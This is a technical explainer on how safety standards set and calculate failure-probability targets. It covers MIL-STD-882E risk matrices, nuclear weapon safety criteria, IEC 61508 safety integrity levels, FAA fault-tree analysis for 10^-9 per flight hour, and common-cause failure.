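Edition E also dropped the term "residual risk", the risk left after all protective measures. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that programmes had been accepting this risk once, "closing" the hazard and then no longer looking for further reductions. Since 2007 the Pentagon has required the risk to be accepted before people, equipment or the environment are ever exposed to a known hazard, including during tests.

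Change 1 to edition E, dated September 2023, did not alter the probability bands. Its main purpose, according to Hales (2023) in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, was to add measures against civilian harm, such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and that edition F would follow if the Pentagon approved a revision. The U.S. Air Force still refers its Arnold test centre to edition E with Change 1 in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026).

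### Why software gets no probability level

The Department of Defense considers it "difficult at best" to determine the probability that a single software function will fail. Software is usually written for one application, so there are no failure records from similar products. Edition E therefore rates software by the harm it could contribute to and by how much control it has.

There are five control categories. Category 1 software controls hazardous equipment autonomously, and nobody can step in to prevent an accident. Category 2 software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism or an operator to intervene. Category 3 software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and there are several independent protections. Category 4 software only gives operators safety information, and they do not have to act on it to avoid an accident. Category 5 software has no effect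 on safety.

A second matrix combines the control category with severity to give a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines the "level of rigour", the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo. If the gun's software could fire it with no possibility of intervention, and a shot could kill, the index would be 1. The programme would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. If a person had to complete the firing command and the gun had redundant, independent protections, the index would be 2, and the programme would no longer have to analyse the code. Designers can therefore reduce the work by giving the software less control.

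If a programme skips the work required for index 1, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk, which a top acquisition official must then accept. Completing the work raises confidence in the software but does not produce a failure rate. The standard's guidance says only that the work may make a software-caused accident less likely. An analyst building a fault tree that mixes hardware and software therefore has no measured number to enter for the software.

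### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

In 2008 the risk analyst Cox argued that risk matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The matrix in MIL-STD-882E has both problems.

Two fatal hazards with lifetime probabilities of 9 × 10^-4 and 10^-6 both have the code 1D, although the first is 900 times more likely. In a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, we would expect nine fatal accidents from the first and 0.01 from the second. Smith's examples include two "remote" results, 1.08 × 10^-4 and 1.3 × 10^-6, that differ by a factor of 83.

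The matrix can also rank a financial risk above one with a much larger expected loss. A one in a million chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $10 but is rated serious (1D). A nine in a thousand chance of losing $900,000 has an expected loss of $8,100 but is rated only medium (3C). A programme might reasonably give more weight to one huge loss than to many small ones with the same total, but hardly 810 times as much.

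*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses edition C. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are classed as frequent, but the small one is rated medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the large one is rated high. Yet the small leak adds up to more than 52 pounds a week. This example is less convincing, because an analyst could treat the small leak as one continuous spill, and a sudden release may do more damage than a slow one.

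According to Cox, a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Talbot, a risk practitioner who defends matrices, points out that Cox called for using them with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, not for abolishing them.

A better defence is that the military matrix is mainly used to decide who must accept a risk. Edition D calls its risk categories "arbitrary" and says that programmes often use them to trigger reports to management or formal acceptance. When a Pentagon working group looked for a commercial standard to replace MIL-STD-882E, it rejected the only serious candidate, according to Hales partly because the candidate had no mandatory matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before people were exposed to it. Two hazards that differ by a factor of 900 can sensibly go to the same official,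 just as a £10,000 purchase and a £9 million one might need the same director's signature.

This defence covers only part of what programmes do with the matrix. Edition D also recommends using the ratings to decide which hazards to fix first, where a 900-fold difference matters a great deal. The official who signs also needs to know about the difference. For serious and high risks, the Air Force therefore requires an estimate of expected future losses alongside the code. In its example, a hazard that destroys an aircraft has a probability of 10^-5 per flight hour, and it gets the same code in a 100-hour test programme as in a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year. The test programme has about one chance in a thousand of losing an aircraft to it, while the fleet can expect to lose one every year.

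### Nuclear weapons

A few military hazards have numerical limits. Smith mentions a requirement that the probability of an inadvertent detonation be below 10^-6. He also lists nuclear systems and fuzes among the fields with probabilistic safety requirements.

The US criteria for accidental nuclear detonation date from 1968. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Later in 1968, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons matters, set two limits for a weapon that has not received its arming signals. The probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed 10^-9 over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, or 10^-6 per accident, such as a fire or a crash.

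The first limit is far stricter than the airliner figure of one in a billion per hour, because it allows the same probability over a weapon's whole lifetime. If a weapon lasts 25 years, or about 219,000 hours, 10^-9 per lifetime is roughly 5 × 10^-15 per hour. The second limit applies only once an accident has happened. If one weapon in a thousand has a serious accident during its life, accidents at this limit add another 10^-9 to each weapon's average lifetime risk. For 10,000 weapons at both limits, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation over their lifetimes would be about one in 50,000.

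Engineers at Sandia Laboratories, which designed the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, could not crash a million bombs to check the second limit, so they looked for designs whose behaviour in an accident they could predict from physics. In the 1970s they enclosed the parts needed to detonate the weapon in a barrier that kept out stray electricity. Power could get in only through "strong links", switches that withstand severe heat and shock and respond to a distinctive signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate. Inside the barrier they put "weak links", components essential for detonation that fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links can give way.

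Two strong links that each let power through in one accident in a thousand would together meet the second limit only if they failed independently. The weak links matter because independence is hard to guarantee when the same fire heats both strong links.

The strong links give no protection if a crash sets off the conventional explosive directly. A separate criterion therefore limits the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT to at most 10^-6 if the explosive goes off at any one point. Designers meet this limit through the shape and materials of the nuclear core, and some later weapons also used an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. Weapons without the strong and weak links were still in the US stockpile in 1990, more than twenty years after Walske set the limits.

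## How does IEC 61508 decide how reliable a safety function must be?

Under IEC 61508, a company sets a separate reliability target for each safety function, which is one specific protective action, such as shutting the inlet valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The company decides how often it could tolerate a particular accident and works out how often the accident would happen with the protection already in place. It then makes the safety function reliable enough to bring that frequency down to the tolerable level.

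### From a tolerable accident rate to a target

The tolerable rate comes from outside the standard. The IEC defines tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It refers companies to the law, regulators' guidelines, industry standards and discussions with those involved. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives once in 10,000 years as a common limit in the offshore oil and gas industry for losing a main safety feature such as the escape routes. The limit for any one event that could cause such a loss is often ten times stricter.

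A worker may face dozens of hazards, so a limit on their total risk must be divided among them. The IEC suggests giving each safety function a percentage of that limit, based on experience with similar plants. British aviation regulators similarly divided their total among a hundred failure conditions.

The next step is a division. If D is the number of demands on the function per year and PFD is its probability of failure on demand, then:

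accidents per year = D × PFD

Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once in ten years, and the owner can tolerate a rupture rate of 2 × 10^-5 per year, or once in 50,000 years. The required probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 2 × 10^-5 ÷ 0.1 = 2 × 10^-4. The safety function may therefore fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which puts it in SIL 3, the second strictest of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

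Other protection lowers the reliability required of the safety function. If the tank also has a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten, only one dangerous rise in pressure per century gets past the valve. The function can then have a PFD of 2 × 10^-3, which is SIL 2. The requirement would also be SIL 2 without the valve if the owner tolerated a rupture every 5,000 years, so the level depends as much on the choice of tolerable rate as on the engineering.

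### The four levels

The last column of the table converts the IEC's hourly limits to yearly ones, rounding a year to 10,000 hours.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 up to 10^-4 | 10^-9 up to 10^-8 | 10^-5 up to 10^-4 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 up to 10^-3 | 10^-8 up to 10^-7 | 10^-4 up to 10^-3 |
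| SIL 2 | 10^-3 up to 10^-2 | 10^-7 up to 10^-6 | 10^-3 up to 10^-2 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 up to 10^-1 | 10^-6 up to 10^-5 | 10^-2 up to 10^-1 |

"Low demand" means no more than one demand a year, and "high demand" means more than one. A continuous function is part of normal operation, as in railway signalling.

*An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (MTL Instruments, 2002) explains that the low-demand and hourly figures differ by a factor of 10^4 because a year has about 10^4 hours. At one demand a year, a function with a PFD of 10^-4 allows 10^-4 accidents a year, or about 10^-8 an hour. The two scales therefore permit the same accident rate at the boundary between low and high demand.

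When demands come less than once a year, the same SIL allows fewer accidents in low-demand mode than in continuous mode. If the demand comes once in ten years, a low-demand SIL 3 function allows between 10^-5 and 10^-4 accidents a year. A continuous SIL 3 function allows ten times as many, so the SIL alone does not show how often accidents will happen.

Functions that face frequent demands need an hourly failure limit because D × PFD overestimates their accident rate. Suppose a function develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and mechanics test it every year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the PFD is ½ × 0.01 × 1, or 0.005. With 100 demands a year, D × PFD gives 0.5 accidents a year, fifty times the rate at which the function fails. But the first demand after a fault would cause an accident and reveal the fault. If someone then repairs it, accidents can't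 outnumber faults, so the accident rate stays close to the failure rate even if demands become more frequent.

### Layers of protection and risk graphs

Few accidents have only one cause or one safeguard, so layers of protection analysis, a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, lists them in a table. Each row is an event that could start the accident, with its yearly frequency, and each column is a layer of protection, with its probability of failing. Analysts multiply along each row and add up the results.

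In Lundteigen's example, a tank with the existing protection would reach an explosive overpressure once in 833 years, while the owner's limit is once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a PFD of 0.05 reduces this to once in about 16,700 years. That function only has to meet SIL 1 because the other layers already provide most of the risk reduction.

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, so analysts give the ordinary control system no credit if its own failure caused the problem. Otherwise, they can credit it with stopping at most nine events in ten, because claiming more would mean claiming SIL 1 for equipment not built to the standard.

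A risk graph is a branching chart that requires less arithmetic. The IEC took it from the German draft standard DIN 19250. Analysts choose branches according to how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could escape and how likely the event is. The last branch leads to a SIL. The IEC also describes a matrix that uses the severity of the event.

These charts rely on numbers even when none are printed on them. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on machinery and process plant, points out that a SIL is quantitative, so deriving one from a risk assessment implicitly quantifies parts of that assessment. Suppose a machine makes a potentially fatal movement once a year, a worker is within reach a tenth of the time, and the worker fails to get clear one time in ten. Without protection there would be 10^-2 deaths a year. If the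 limit is 10^-5, the safety function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. A chart can do the same calculation by assigning one point to each power of ten and adding the points. The report also calculates the tolerable accident rates implied by published graphs and matrices.

Charts of this kind tend to be conservative. The IEC explains that their designers may set the ranges so that even a case at the worst end of every range meets the risk limit, and very few real cases are that bad. If three factors are each three times better than the worst value in their range, the chart overstates the risk by a factor of 27, which is more than one SIL.

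The result of any of these methods can also be revised. The IEC report accepts that other considerations can override the quantitative logic "in many cases and for good reasons". Lundteigen calls the approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because regulations and national guidelines can also determine the requirement.

### Why the bands stop where they do

The lowest failure rates that a single safety system may claim, 10^-5 per demand and 10^-9 per hour, are based on what the IEC considers achievable at present for relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, and not on how much risk people will accept. The IEC acknowledges that simpler systems may do better. If the calculated target is below 10^-5 per demand, the designers have to change the plant or add another layer of protection.

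Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run a function that reliable. Railways do use it, because signalling has few other layers of protection to help reduce the risk. At the low end, the standard does not cover a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own without reaching SIL 1.

The IEC's limit of 10^-9 per hour equals aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but it covers one safety system, whereas an aircraft may reach a catastrophic condition only after several systems have failed. Nuclear plants have sought PFDs far below the IEC's limit of 10^-5 for one system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a PFD of 10^-7, and that the one for the proposed UK EPR reactor needed 10^-9. Under the IEC's limit, a plant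 could claim 10^-9 only by combining at least two systems that fail independently, for instance one at 10^-5 and one at 10^-4.

The IEC's reason for the lowest figures does not explain why each band is a factor of ten wide. A failure rate derived from a tolerable risk, as in the IEC's technical report, could fall anywhere on the scale. Steps of ten suit the scoring charts, where one more point of risk raises the required SIL by one.

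The IEC's February 2025 draft of the third edition repeats both limits and the words "at the present time" from the 2010 edition. IEC (2026) lists the vote on the third edition as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The changes include clarifying how the standard applies to artificial intelligence.

### The calculated half

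A SIL combines a calculation for random hardware failures with required practices for systematic failures. MTL, which sells safety equipment, illustrates the calculation with a pressure vessel whose control system might fail once a year. A disc would then burst and release the contents into the air. The owner will tolerate a 10 per cent chance of this in ten years, or roughly one release a century, so the safety function needs a PFD of at most 10^-2. MTL classifies this as SIL 2 because a value on the boundary between two levels requires the stricter one.

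The function measures the pressure and opens a valve that empties the vessel into a storage tank. The PFD of each part is half its rate of undetected dangerous failures multiplied by the time between tests.

| Part | Undetected dangerous failures per year | Time between tests | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 10^-5 | 1 year | 0.5 × 10^-5 |
| Isolator for the sensor signal | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1 year | 6 × 10^-5 |
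| Two trip switches, either of which is enough | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 1 year | 0.6 × 10^-5 |
| Isolator for the valve signal | 0 | None | 0 |
| Valve and actuator | 10^-3 | 1 week | 1 × 10^-5 |
| **Whole function** | | | **8.1 × 10^-5** |

Testing the valve once a year instead of once a week would raise its PFD to 5 × 10^-4 and the total sevenfold, to about 5.7 × 10^-4. The figure for the two switches is optimistic because MTL multiplied their separate failure rates without allowing for a shared cause of failure. Engineers usually allow for this with a correction called the beta factor.

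The total of 8.1 × 10^-5 falls in the SIL 4 band, but MTL claims only SIL 2. The standard also limits the SIL according to how many faults the hardware can survive and what share of its failures are either safe or detected. If that share is between 60 and 90 per cent, a complex device supports SIL 1 on its own and SIL 2 in a pair. No single device can support SIL 4, however low its failure rate. These rules partly protect against overly optimistic failure data. A manufacturer with good field records, sometimes called "proven in use" data, can follow a simpler version of the rules.

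### The half that is a list of practices

For systematic failures, including all software faults, the standard has tables of techniques graded by SIL. Lundteigen reproduces several of these tables. Organised project management is mandatory at every level, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Automated checks for error-prone programming constructs are "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, so a developer who leaves them out has to explain why. At SIL 1 and 2, the standard makes no recommendation for or against them.

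Manufacturers turn such tables into rules for their customers. For example, ABB sells a safety controller that engineers can program in several languages. For safety applications, ABB forbids loops in one of these languages and allows another, which is based on flow charts, only up to SIL 2.

"Systematic capability" is the IEC's term for the confidence that these practices give in a component. The required SIL applies to the complete safety function, from sensor to valve, so using a controller certified for SIL 3 doesn't make the whole function SIL 3. The draft third edition distinguishes systematic capability from SIL more clearly.

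The practices are supposed to make systematic faults so rare compared with hardware failures that analysts can ignore them, though no calculation connects the practices to the hardware failure figure. A developer who has met all the requirements can then claim the numerical target for the whole function.

### What failure rate do the practices deliver?

Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreed answer to this. They thought it reasonable in principle to demand better practices for more critical software, but they saw little hard evidence of how well the practices worked, and nobody was collecting it. For instance, nobody recorded how often a property that developers had "proved" of their software later turned out to be false.

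They also argued that the practices are the wrong kind of evidence. Most aim to prevent faults, remove them or show that there are none, so following them can raise the probability that software is free of faults, but it provides little evidence of how often faulty software would fail. Suppose good practice justifies 99 per cent confidence that a program has no dangerous fault. If a faulty version would fail on one demand in 100, the overall PFD is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-4. If it would fail on every demand, the PFD is 10^-2. The same evidence is therefore compatible with figures two SILs apart.

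MTL defends the practice-based approach by arguing that there is no better option. If engineers could measure the rate of dangerous failures, it argues, they would not need SILs. But they can't support a claimed rate with evidence for software and other complex systems, so they use the SIL to decide how rigorous the development must be. Lundteigen adds that a failure probability is of little use to a programmer choosing a language or a test method, while a SIL comes with specific instructions. Lundteigen also considers the calculated probability a poor guide by itself, because it leaves out some types of failure and depends on uncertain data.

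Some engineers go further and reject probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think using them wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini respect this view but reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that the practices they prefer make accidents less frequent, which is itself a claim about probability.

The defence justifies spending more effort where failure would do more harm, but not using the SIL 3 figure for software in a calculation of accident rates. In the tank example, the hardware could meet its PFD of 2 × 10^-4 while a software fault disabled the function on one demand in 1,000. The tank would then rupture at about 1.2 × 10^-4 per year, six times the tolerable rate. With one demand every ten years, the fault would cause a failure about once in 10,000 years at a single plant. Even if 1,000 identical plants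 shared their records, the first failure would occur after about ten years on average.

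## How is a probability of 10^-9 calculated for an aircraft design?

Analysts work out which combinations of failures would cause a failure condition and estimate how likely each combination is on an average flight. They add up these probabilities and divide by the length of the flight in hours. For a catastrophic condition, the result has to be about 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The 2024 US rule also sets two separate limits on hidden faults.

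### Listing what could go wrong

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment early in the design. For each function of the aircraft, such as braking, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They don't need to know how the system works inside. The FAA gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its failures result in false alerts, misleading information or no prediction at all.

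Engineers then put each failure condition into a severity class, which sets its probability limit. They have to allow for circumstances that would make the failure worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, and for other systems that could do the same job. The class doesn't depend on whether the law requires the equipment. For example, a transponder may be compulsory even though losing it is only a minor problem, and an optional autopilot may have catastrophic failure conditions.

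### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

For each serious condition, analysts draw a fault tree with the condition at the top and its possible causes below, joined by "gates". They add the probabilities of the events below an OR gate, because any one of those events is enough to cause the event above it. They multiply the probabilities of the events below an AND gate, because all of them must happen to cause the event above.

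Suppose two pumps supply hydraulic pressure through a single valve. Each pump fails on one flight in 10,000 and the valve on one in 10 million. The aircraft loses pressure if both pumps fail or if the valve fails:

(10^-4 × 10^-4) + 10^-7 = 1.1 × 10^-7 per flight

The probability that both pumps fail is tiny because the second pump has to fail on one of the few flights on which the first also fails. In 100 million flights, the first pump fails on 10,000 and, if the failures are independent, the second also fails on about one of those. Adding probabilities at an OR gate slightly overstates the total because it double-counts flights on which both events happen. For independent events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of at least one is 0.28, not 0.3. The error is negligible for probabilities as small as those in an aircraft analysis.

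This tree has two minimal cut sets, failure of the valve alone and failure of both pumps together. Failure of the valve and one pump would also cause the loss, but that combination isn't minimal because the valve failure is enough. If losing pressure were catastrophic, the design would be unacceptable however low the total probability, because one of its cut sets is a single failure.

Duplicating ordinary parts can give a system a very low probability of failure. MathPages calculates how reliable each part must be for a combined failure rate of 10^-10 per hour on a ten-hour flight. A part with no backup could fail only once in ten billion hours. If two parts must both fail, each can fail once in about 316,000 hours, or 36 years. With three parts, each can fail once in 10,000 hours, and with four, once in about 1,800 hours, or eleven weeks.

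Fault trees can also include outside events. The FAA accepts a probability of 3.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment. If the extinguishing system were unavailable 1% of the time, the probability of an uncontrolled fire would be 3.5 × 10^-10 per flight hour.

### Failure rates and exposure times

Where possible, analysts take failure rates from the service records of the same or similar parts. They can't practically examine every way a modern microchip might fail, so they may assume that any failure of the chip causes the condition they are studying.

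Analysts multiply each part's failure rate by an exposure time, which is the time between one confirmation that the part works and the next. If the crew would notice a failure at once, the exposure time is one flight. If the failure is latent, meaning that it stays hidden until someone checks the part, the exposure time is the interval between checks. For example, suppose a part fails at a rate of 10^-6 per hour on an aircraft making 2.5-hour flights. If the crew would notice the failure, its probability is 2.5 × 10^-6 per flight. If the failure is latent and mechanics check the part every 1,000 hours, the probability that the part has failed reaches 10^-3 just before each check, which is 400 times higher. If nobody checks it during a life of 60,000 hours, the probability reaches about 6 per cent.

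The inspection schedule is therefore part of the calculation. Doubling an inspection interval doubles the probability of every cut set that contains one failure checked at that interval. When compliance depends on a check, the manufacturer may have to make it a certification maintenance requirement, a mandatory item in the aircraft's maintenance instructions. The FAA calls periodic checks an "undesirable" substitute for automatic monitoring where such monitoring is practical.

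The last step, dividing by the average flight length, lets one limit cover both short-haul and long-haul aircraft. In an example from MathPages, a fault can occur only in the first half hour of a flight and has a probability of 10^-8 per flight. On an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights, this averages 10^-9 per hour. On one that makes two-hour flights, it averages 5 × 10^-9 per hour, because it takes off five times as often in the same number of flight hours.

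### Seven cut sets

Appendix D of the FAA's 2024 circular gives a sample calculation for an unnamed catastrophic condition on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. In the table, A marks an active failure, which is apparent on the flight when it happens, and L marks a latent one. The exposure time is 1,000 hours for L001, 100 hours for L002 and 10 hours for the other latent failures.

| Cut set | Active failures, probability per flight | Latent failures, probability by the next check | Product | Limits on latent failures |
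|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001: 2.5 × 10^-7 | L001: 4 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | Fails on latency |
| 2 | A002: 5 × 10^-5 | L003: 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-10 | Fails on residual risk |
| 3 | A004: 2.5 × 10^-5 | L003: 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Fails on residual risk |
| 4 | A004: 2.5 × 10^-5 | L005: 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Passes |
| 5 | A002: 5 × 10^-5; A005: 2.5 × 10^-6 | None | 1.25 × 10^-10 | Do not apply |
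| 6 | A003: 1.6 × 10^-6 | L004: 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-12 | Passes |
| 7 | A002: 5 × 10^-5 | L001: 4 × 10^-3; L002: 5 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-10 | Do not apply |
| **Total** | | | **2.2 × 10^-9** | |

Dividing the total by 2.5 gives 8.9 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the limit. This figure is somewhat pessimistic because it uses the probability of each latent failure at the end of its interval. Averaging over the interval would lower it to roughly 5 × 10^-10.

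The design still fails, because the 2024 rule sets two further limits for any catastrophe that needs only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. (Cut set 5 has no latent failure and cut set 7 needs three failures, so the limits don't apply to them.)

Under the latency limit, the latent failures that pair with a given active failure may have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. A001 pairs with L001, whose probability of 4 in 1,000 is over the limit. Checking L001 every 250 hours would meet the limit and also cut the total to 5.6 × 10^-10 per hour.

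The residual risk limit applies once the latent failure has happened. The active failures that could then complete the catastrophe must have a combined probability on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour or less. After L003, either A002 or A004 would be enough, and their rates add up to 3 × 10^-5 per flight hour. The figure in the FAA's table is 7.5 × 10^-5 because the table labels probabilities per flight as probabilities per hour. Both figures exceed the limit, even with the factor of two that the FAA usually allows at this level. A002 alone, at 2 × 10^-5, would be within that allowance.

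Checking L003 a little more often would not reduce the residual risk, which is the risk once L003 has failed. To reduce it, the engineers would have to make the other parts more reliable, add another backup, or fit a self-test that reveals the fault before the next flight. With a self-test, a failure of L003 could not stay hidden for more than one flight, so the two extra limits would no longer apply.

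### Why the average was not enough

On a flight that leaves with L003 already failed, the chance of catastrophe is 7.5 × 10^-5, or about one in 13,000. The average risk over all flights is much lower because so few leave in that state. The FAA calls the risk on such a flight "specific risk". The latency limit restricts how many flights leave with a hidden fault, and the residual risk limit restricts how dangerous each of them is.

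In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, a device that slows an aircraft after landing. A short circuit then deployed the reverser in flight, and the two faults together caused a crash that killed 223 people. The FAA also found reports of latent, or hidden, failures that had not yet been followed by a second failure, such as a faulty fire extinguisher switch that would have mattered only in an engine fire.

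Both limits are based on what existing designs could achieve. An advisory group of regulators and manufacturers chose 10^-5 because parts in duplicated systems typically achieved it, and companies might have had to redesign systems with good safety records to meet a stricter figure. The group chose 1 in 1,000 after finding that latent failures in existing safety analyses very rarely exceeded it. The original 10^-9 was instead derived from a tolerable accident rate.

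Meeting both limits does not guarantee 10^-9. A pair of failures exactly at both limits would have a probability of 10^-3 × 10^-5 = 10^-8 per hour, which is ten times too high. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the active failure can have a rate of at most about 10^-6 per hour. Manufacturers must also show that it would be impractical to make the system tolerate a further fault.

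The FAA had proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover even a latent failure that needed four other failures to do any harm. In the final rule, the FAA kept the strict limit for pairs of failures and moved the broader limit into guidance, as one way for a manufacturer to show that it has limited how long latent failures last.

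### Pilots who always respond

The fault tree has no figures for mistakes by pilots or mechanics, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify. Specialists instead judge, sometimes using a simulator, whether the crew would recognise the warning and have time to act. If they are satisfied, the analysis can assume the crew responds successfully; otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

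The probability that a pilot will respond correctly seems hard to estimate. Assessors must consider the pilot's training, the complexity of the task, smoke in the cockpit and how many other things have failed. There is no record of how crews respond in unusual emergencies comparable to the failure records for parts such as relays.

Leaving out the probability of pilot error can greatly change the result. Suppose a failure occurs at 10^-5 per hour and is fatal unless the pilots respond correctly. If the analysis assumes that they always do, the failure adds nothing to the calculated probability of a catastrophe. If they respond incorrectly once in 1,000 times, the failure causes catastrophes at 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit. In 2022 the FAA said it was researching pilots' responses to failures, as a 2020 law required, and might use the results to update its guidance.

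### The dispute over Appendix F

Appendix F of the circular gives the formulas for the average probability per flight hour. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the 2024 text is incoherent. The article's unnamed author reports helping to write the latest edition of ARP 4761, the industry's manual of safety assessment methods.

According to the article, the draft that the FAA published for comment told analysts to work out the probability of the failure condition on each flight, add up the results and divide by the number of flights. The final text keeps this method for a part that the operator checks before each flight. For a part whose state is unknown, it gives a different formula:

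[P(prior) + (1 − P(prior)) × P(flight)] ÷ N

P(prior) is the chance that the part failed before "the certain flight", P(flight) is the chance that it fails during that flight, and N is the number of flights in the period. The appendix doesn't specify which flight it means, and the result depends on this because P(prior) grows with every flight since the last check. The formula also covers only one part, whereas most failure conditions involve several.

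The objection is right that the formula is incomplete, but the formula makes sense if "the certain flight" is the last one before the check. The expression in square brackets is then the chance that the part fails at some point in the interval, and dividing it by N gives the average chance per flight that the fault begins. This fits the circular's definition, which is based on how many times a condition will occur.

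More seriously, the result does not account for how long the fault lasts. For the same part, which fails at 10^-6 per hour and is checked every 1,000 hours, or 400 flights, the new formula gives 10^-3 ÷ 400 ÷ 2.5 = 10^-6 per flight hour. This is well within the 10^-5 limit for a major failure condition. The older method counts every flight on which the fault is present and gives about 2 × 10^-4, twenty times the limit. Checking the part only every 10,000 hours would hardly change the new result, although aircraft would fly with the fault about ten times as often.

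MathPages overstates the problem when it claims that the circular "can't be used to make any compliance showings at all". The two methods agree when a condition causes an immediate accident, because the condition then begins and ends on the same flight. The text of the appendix also still says to add up the probabilities for each flight and divide by the number of flights. The defect matters for conditions that can stay hidden from start to finish. For those, manufacturers can propose the older formula, which EASA still uses.

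MathPages also objects to the FAA's practice of dividing by one hour when a danger is confined to one phase of flight. This is a disagreement about policy, but the practice has an odd result. A fault that can occur only in the first half hour, with a probability of 10^-8 per flight, fails the 10^-9 target even on an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights. A fault that is just as likely to destroy the aircraft on each flight, but whose risk is spread evenly over the ten hours, would pass.

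## What happens to the calculated figure when failures are not independent?

The calculated probability of system failure can be hundreds or thousands of times too low. A fault tree multiplies the probabilities of failures that must happen together, which is correct only if each failure is equally likely whether or not the others occur. When several failures can share a cause, that cause often determines how often the whole system fails, so making the individual parts more reliable lowers the system's failure rate much less than calculated.

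### What the multiplication assumes

For any two failures A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the chance of B when A has happened. Analysts may replace it with the ordinary chance of B only if the two chances are equal. The two hydraulic pumps in the earlier fault tree each fail on one flight in 10,000, so if they are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. But if dirty fluid sometimes damages both, the second pump might fail on one in 100 of the flights on which the first has failed, and both would then fail on one flight in a million.

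Failures can be dependent without any physical connection. Suppose mechanics test two idle shut-off valves on the same day each year, and either valve can develop a hidden fault at any time. Each valve is more likely to be faulty the longer it has been since the last test. If one is faulty, that test was probably many months ago, so the other is more likely to be faulty too. Averaged over the year, the chance that both are faulty is a third higher than the product of their average chances. That difference hardly matters when the bands are a factor of ten wide, but a shared cause can produce a far larger one.

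### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, which corrects a calculation for common-cause failure, is the share of one channel's failures that hit all the channels at once. A channel is one of several sets of equipment that can each do the same job. For two channels that each have a probability p of failing on demand, the chance that both fail is approximately:

βp + p²

The table uses two channels with p = 10^-4.

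| Share of failures that hit both channels | Joint failures from shared causes | Joint failures by coincidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10^-8 | 10^-8 |
| 0.01% | 10^-8 | 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-8 |
| 1% | 10^-6 | about 10^-8 | about 10^-6 |
| 10% | 10^-5 | about 10^-8 | about 10^-5 |

If only one failure in a hundred is shared, the pair fails a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggests. The error stays within a factor of two only if no more than one failure in 10,000 is shared.

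The relative error grows as the channels become more reliable. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable and β stays at 1 per cent, simultaneous independent failures become a hundred times rarer but shared failures only ten times rarer. Adding a third channel hardly helps. It would cut the probability of all three failing independently to 10^-12, but the probability of a shared cause disabling every channel would still be 10^-6.

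A nuclear plant that combined a system with a failure probability of 10^-5 per demand and one at 10^-4 could claim 10^-9 for the pair only if their failures were independent. If 1 per cent of the better system's failures also disabled the other, the pair's failure probability would be about 10^-7 per demand.

### Choosing beta with a questionnaire

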